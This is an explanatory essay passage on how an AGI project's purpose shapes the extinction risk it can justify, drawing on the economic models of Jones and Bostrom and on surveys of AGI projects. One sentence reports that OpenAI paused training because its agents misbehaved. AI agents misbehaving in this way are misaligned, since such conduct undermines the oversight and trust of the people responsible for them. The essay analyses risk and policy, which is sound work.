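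The monitoring team wants to notice outbreaks sooner. If cases double every four days, an alarm that comes 12 days earlier comes when there are 100 cases instead of 800. The team can test its system by hiding records of imaginary outbreaks in the data and measuring how quickly the system finds them. Much of the team's work is persuading hospitals and governments to share records and making those records comparable. A more intelligent system wouldn't help much if a government kept its first cases secret.

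All six teams could truthfully say they are using AI to help humanity fight epidemics. An outsider would learn more about their purposes from how they divide their effort.

### How much risk a purpose can justify

The teams should also accept different amounts of danger. Suppose that using the system carries some probability p of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. If only the number of lives matters, and the treatment would save 2 million, the team breaks even when

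p × 8 billion = 2 million

This gives p = 0.025%, or one chance in 4,000. The system and its dangers are the same for the advisory and labour teams, but if better advice to officials would save 200,000 lives, the advisory team should accept at most one chance in 40,000. If the labour team would only save money, this calculation doesn't justify any risk.

A general version compares two futures. Let V₀ be the value of the future without the system and V₁ its value if people use the system and all goes well, and count a catastrophe as zero. Using the system is worthwhile if

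(1 − p) × V₁ > V₀, or p < 1 − V₀/V₁

A purpose determines what V₀ and V₁ measure. If success would make the future 5% better, the highest acceptable risk is about 4.8%. If success would make it twice as good, the limit is 50%. People who want machines to replace humanity would also define zero value differently, because they could still value a future without people.

### Jones's break-even condition

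The AI research team can't count the lives it would save in this epidemic, because most of the benefits it hopes for would come later and spread through the whole economy. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, offers a way to weigh such benefits against the risk of extinction. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

In his simpler model, society chooses how long to use a powerful AI. Each year of use makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but carries a probability δ of ending humanity. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones treats all the growth and all the danger as arriving at once, after which survivors enjoy the same consumption forever. If u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year at consumption c, and death counts as zero,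 society should choose T to make this as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The size of the population and the weight given to the future multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best T.

Using the AI for slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is δ × u(c), because there is a chance δ of losing everything. The benefit is g × c × u′(c), where g × c is the extra consumption and u′(c) is the well-being that each extra unit brings. Society should stop when the two are equal:

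δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the break-even condition:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it for the United States from what people will pay to avoid danger. A year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year. If the danger is 1% a year, the ratio of growth to danger, g/δ, is 10. People now value a year of life at 6 years' consumption, so society should use the AI until they are rich enough to value it at 10. If the danger is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, and society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones made up both figures for the danger, and nobody can measure it well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

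### How quickly extra wealth loses its value

The answer also depends on a number economists call γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is more than 1, well-being has a ceiling. With a danger of 1% a year, Jones finds:

| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction |
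|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The ceiling explains the sudden drop between the rows for 1 and 2. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, Jones's figures imply that u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Well-being is therefore 6 today, would rise to 6.5 if consumption doubled, and could never exceed 7 however much consumption grew. A person with these preferences would be foolish to risk much for wealth, because it could raise their well-being by no more than a sixth.

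Jones adds that poorer people have more to gain. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own annual consumption, compared with 6 times for the average person. When the danger is 2% a year and g/δ is 5, the poorer person would want to use the AI and the average person wouldn't, even if they agreed completely about the facts.

### When AI lengthens lives

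A second model replaces the yearly danger with a single chance of extinction at the start. It uses the general formula above, with V₀ and V₁ as the total well-being of people now and later. Jones starts from growth of 2% a year and a death rate of 1% a year, and discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births. With γ = 2, total well-being is proportional to

7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

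where m is the death rate. Without AI this comes to 350 − 25 = 325. If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the second term would vanish and the total would be 350. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

| What a successful AI achieves | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Growth rises from 2% to 3% | 1.5% |
| Growth rises from 2% to 10% | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% |
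| The death rate halves, with growth still at 2% | 26% |
| The death rate halves and growth rises to 10% | 29% |

The figures for 3% growth and for a lower death rate on its own apply Jones's formula to cases he doesn't report. By these figures, someone who wants AGI for economic growth should accept less than a fifth of the risk that someone who wants it for medicine should, and even infinite wealth barely raises the limit. As Jones explains, longer lives and extinction are measured in the same units. A person at the ceiling of well-being gains almost nothing from more money but a great deal from another year at that ceiling.

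This shouldn't encourage the team that wants to treat the virus, because halving the death rate here means raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, and one drug won't do that. The comparison also assumes that people can get longer lives only by accepting the risk. Suppose specialised tools could halve the death rate safely, and AGI would add only faster growth. V₀ then rises from 325 to 438 while V₁ stays at 458, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 29% to about 4%. Anyone who uses medicine to justify a dangerous AGI therefore has to show that safer tools couldn't achieve most of the same medical gains.

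Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the limit on acceptable risk, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only wealth, lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points reduces Jones's limit for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. Part of this rise comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones avoids that problem in a simpler case, where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Someone who cares equally about all generations would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

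These results are hard to believe, and Jones acknowledges an assumption that may explain why. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is much worse and would accept less risk. Jones also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to let society pause while safety improved. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in the extension's results. With the corrected program, a pause is best in some cases. Jones has since studied how much to spend on reducing the risk, in a paper cited in his *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

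### Bostrom on when to launch

Nick Bostrom, who stated the orthogonality thesis, reaches far higher limits than Jones by counting the years of life that people alive today could gain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Launching it would then raise life expectancy if

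(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Waiting might make AI safer, so Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should launch at a 97% risk. But some people would die during the delay. He assumes a constant death rate, which is 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, if people have an average of 40 years left to live. A year's delay is then roughly worth it if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than 2.5% of its present value. Cutting the risk from 20% to 15% is enough, because it raises the chance of success from 80% to 85%, a relative increase of about 6%. Cutting it from 5% to 4% is too little, because the relative increase is only about 1%.

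This explains one of his odder results, that both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour an early launch. Very fast progress soon lowers the risk so much that further waiting gains little, while with very slow progress waiting never gains much. The longest delays come with moderate progress, and most of these are still under ten years unless the starting risk is very high.

But the constant 2.5% death rate overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Among people alive today, the rate will rise only later, as they age. At 0.75%, a one-year delay that cuts the risk from 5% to 4% becomes worthwhile, because 0.9925 × 96% is slightly more than 95%. With realistic ages in the model, longer pauses would probably be worthwhile when the risk is already fairly low.

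Bostrom also considers that people may value the near future more, or may not think a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, which his model of diminishing value allows for. Both assumptions usually make waiting more attractive, but impatient people have a reason to hurry if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

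For many of Bostrom's settings, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. Researchers would learn fastest once they had the actual system, because they could test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work, but progress would slow after they had made the easiest improvements. Bostrom adds that a fixed launch date is worse than a rule that moves the launch earlier if the system keeps passing safety tests and later if it keeps failing. Pausing requires somebody who can make the developer wait when the system is most valuable, and competition makes that difficult.

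### Whose lives count

The best date to launch AGI differs from person to person. An 80-year-old in hospital with the new virus may gain from almost any launch this year, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time left. He rejects the view that 70 years of life are enough for anyone, citing a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year to have excellent health.

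The largest assumption is that only people alive today count. Suppose later generations would live 100,000 years between them for every person alive now, which is about 85,000 years of history at today's birth rate and life expectancy. Extinction would prevent all of it. If a successful AI didn't change that figure, the highest acceptable risk would be

1 − (40 + 100,000)/(1,400 + 100,000) ≈ 1.3%

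The limit falls from 97% to about 1% without any change in the technology. Someone who thinks humanity will probably destroy itself without AI should use a number smaller than 100,000, which raises the limit.

In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse this wider perspective but left it out to limit the length. He emphasises that an overall judgement would have to include other factors. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to quote it in support of acceleration, even though the calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that concern for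 existing people could be one part of a more complicated view, and that it helps to study the parts separately.

The reply is reasonable as a method, because almost everyone gives some weight to people who are already alive. But the critic is right that people will probably repeat "up to 97%" without the condition that nobody born later counts.

Bostrom's reasons for caution about pauses don't depend on that number. A pause that comes too early may achieve nothing and make people unwilling to pause again. Work may move to less careful developers or into military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends. He grants that calling for a pause can do some good even if the call fails, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

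AGI developers may have different interests from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the danger. Suppose a selfish developer will launch at any risk up to 20%, and his system has a 25% chance of killing everyone, so he waits. If a new technique cuts that chance to 15%, he launches earlier than he would have without it, at a risk most people would refuse.

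### What AGI projects said they wanted

If purposes change requirements and acceptable risk this much, developers' stated purposes should predict how they behave. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation, collected some of the earliest systematic data on this. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects. The follow-up, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72.

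The researchers searched the web, academic databases, conference proceedings, the business directory Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They then read what each project had published and classified the project by seven attributes, including the type of institution, its size, its goals and its engagement with safety. For goals, they counted only explicit statements by the project or its members. They didn't classify a company that sold AI products as seeking profit unless the company or its members said so.

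| Stated goal | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Benefit humanity | 38 |
| Advance knowledge, or build AGI as an intellectual achievement | 26 |
| Benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings | 5 |
| Make money for the builders | 3 |
| Benefit ecosystems | 3 |
| Benefit animals | 3 |
| None that the researchers could identify | 18 |

The total is more than 72 because some projects stated several goals. In the 2017 survey, intellectual goals were the most common. With their wider search, Fitzgerald and colleagues found at least 70 projects active in 2017, and among those, humanitarian goals already outnumbered intellectual ones by 33 to 28. So most of the apparent shift came from finding more small companies, which tend to state humanitarian goals, rather than from projects changing their goals.

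Of the 72 projects, 18 did dedicated safety work, 12 acknowledged the issue without working on it, and 4 dismissed it. The researchers couldn't classify the other 38. They counted the first two groups as engaged with safety, which included 11 of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals (55%) and 4 of the 11 with purely intellectual goals (36%).

The difference is in the expected direction, but it is very weak evidence. If two more of the intellectual projects had published a sentence acknowledging safety, the two groups would have been level. Projects with humanitarian goals were also more often companies, which have more reason to publish reassuring statements. The researchers took both goals and safety engagement from public writing, so a project that wrote more about itself was more likely to be recorded as having both. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that projects may misdescribe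 their goals or do safety work in private, and they recommend interviews.

Public statements of purpose can leave out profit. The survey found 45 projects at for-profit companies, but only three projects that stated profit as a goal. Baum noticed the same gap in 2017 and presumed that profit was also a goal for many of the others. The researchers also found 39 projects that advertised work on AGI or something close to it but showed little or no sign of doing any. They suggest that some may have used the term to attract attention.

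The categories are also too broad to predict much. The researchers classed DeepMind as humanitarian because it presented climate change as one of humanity's great challenges, although they thought it might also have cared about nature for its own sake. The six epidemic teams could all count as humanitarian, yet one wants to dismiss the same experts that another wants to advise. To predict what a developer will do, researchers would need to record whether it plans to replace people, how much autonomy it will allow and what would make it stop.

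The survey also predates Anthropic, and it left out deep-learning projects that didn't describe themselves as building AGI, because there were too many to examine. The Future of Life Institute's newer AI Safety Index looks at conduct more directly. In July 2025 it graded seven companies on 33 indicators, such as whether they test for dangerous abilities and protect employees who report problems. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to keep very capable AI under control. The choice of indicators reflects the institute's priorities. The index also doesn't sort companies by purpose, so it can't replace the survey's comparison of goals with safety work.

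Individual cases suggest that people can learn more from specific promises and outside events than from a general purpose. OpenAI rewrote its mission several times, but it paused training in September 2026 because its agents had misbehaved. Anthropic kept its purpose but dropped its 2023 promise to pause. Someone who knew only the two companies' missions could not have predicted either decision. Anthropic's promise at least gave outsiders a definite prediction to check.

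### If everyone trains the same system

A sceptic can argue that purposes matter little because developers with different purposes do nearly the same thing. xAI wants to understand the universe, Meta promises personal empowerment and Anthropic wants powerful AI to arrive safely. All three train a large model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to make it more useful. They buy similar chips and hire from the same small group of researchers.

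In the epidemic example, the treatment team and the advisory team divide their 100 units very differently, but their budgets overlap by 40: 20 on testing, 10 on data, 5 on forecasts and 5 on security. Suppose both teams had already spent 900 units in the same way to build the general system. They would then differ on only 60 of their 1,000 units, or 6%, and an observer comparing their chip orders and electricity bills would see almost no difference.

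The sceptic is largely right about the wording of missions. A company can rewrite its mission without changing any code, and nearly every mission is compatible with training a bigger language model. A general model is also useful for so many purposes that a developer will often build one first and decide later what it is for.

But effort is a poor measure of consequences. A few lines of software that take almost no effort to write can determine whether the system only recommends closing a hospital ward or closes it. The misuse team's strict filter might take a tiny share of the total effort and still stop four more dangerous questions than the lenient one. Similarly, a developer who uses reinforcement learning to reward the system for persuading officials will get a different adviser from one who rewards it for accurate forecasts, even if both started from the same model.

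Companies may also be similar because most of them share the purpose of selling one general assistant to as many customers as possible. Where purposes differ, training can differ too. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures because it wanted to predict them, and Bengio's Scientist AI would need training designed to avoid giving it goals of its own. A company that mainly wanted to automate office work would not build either system.

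Developers with different purposes may also stop at different times, even if they use the same methods. Suppose the treatment team and the AI research team use the same training method, and the treatment team's drug passes its trial in the twelfth month. The treatment team no longer needs a more capable system and can stop training, while the AI research team is still at an early stage and has reason to continue.
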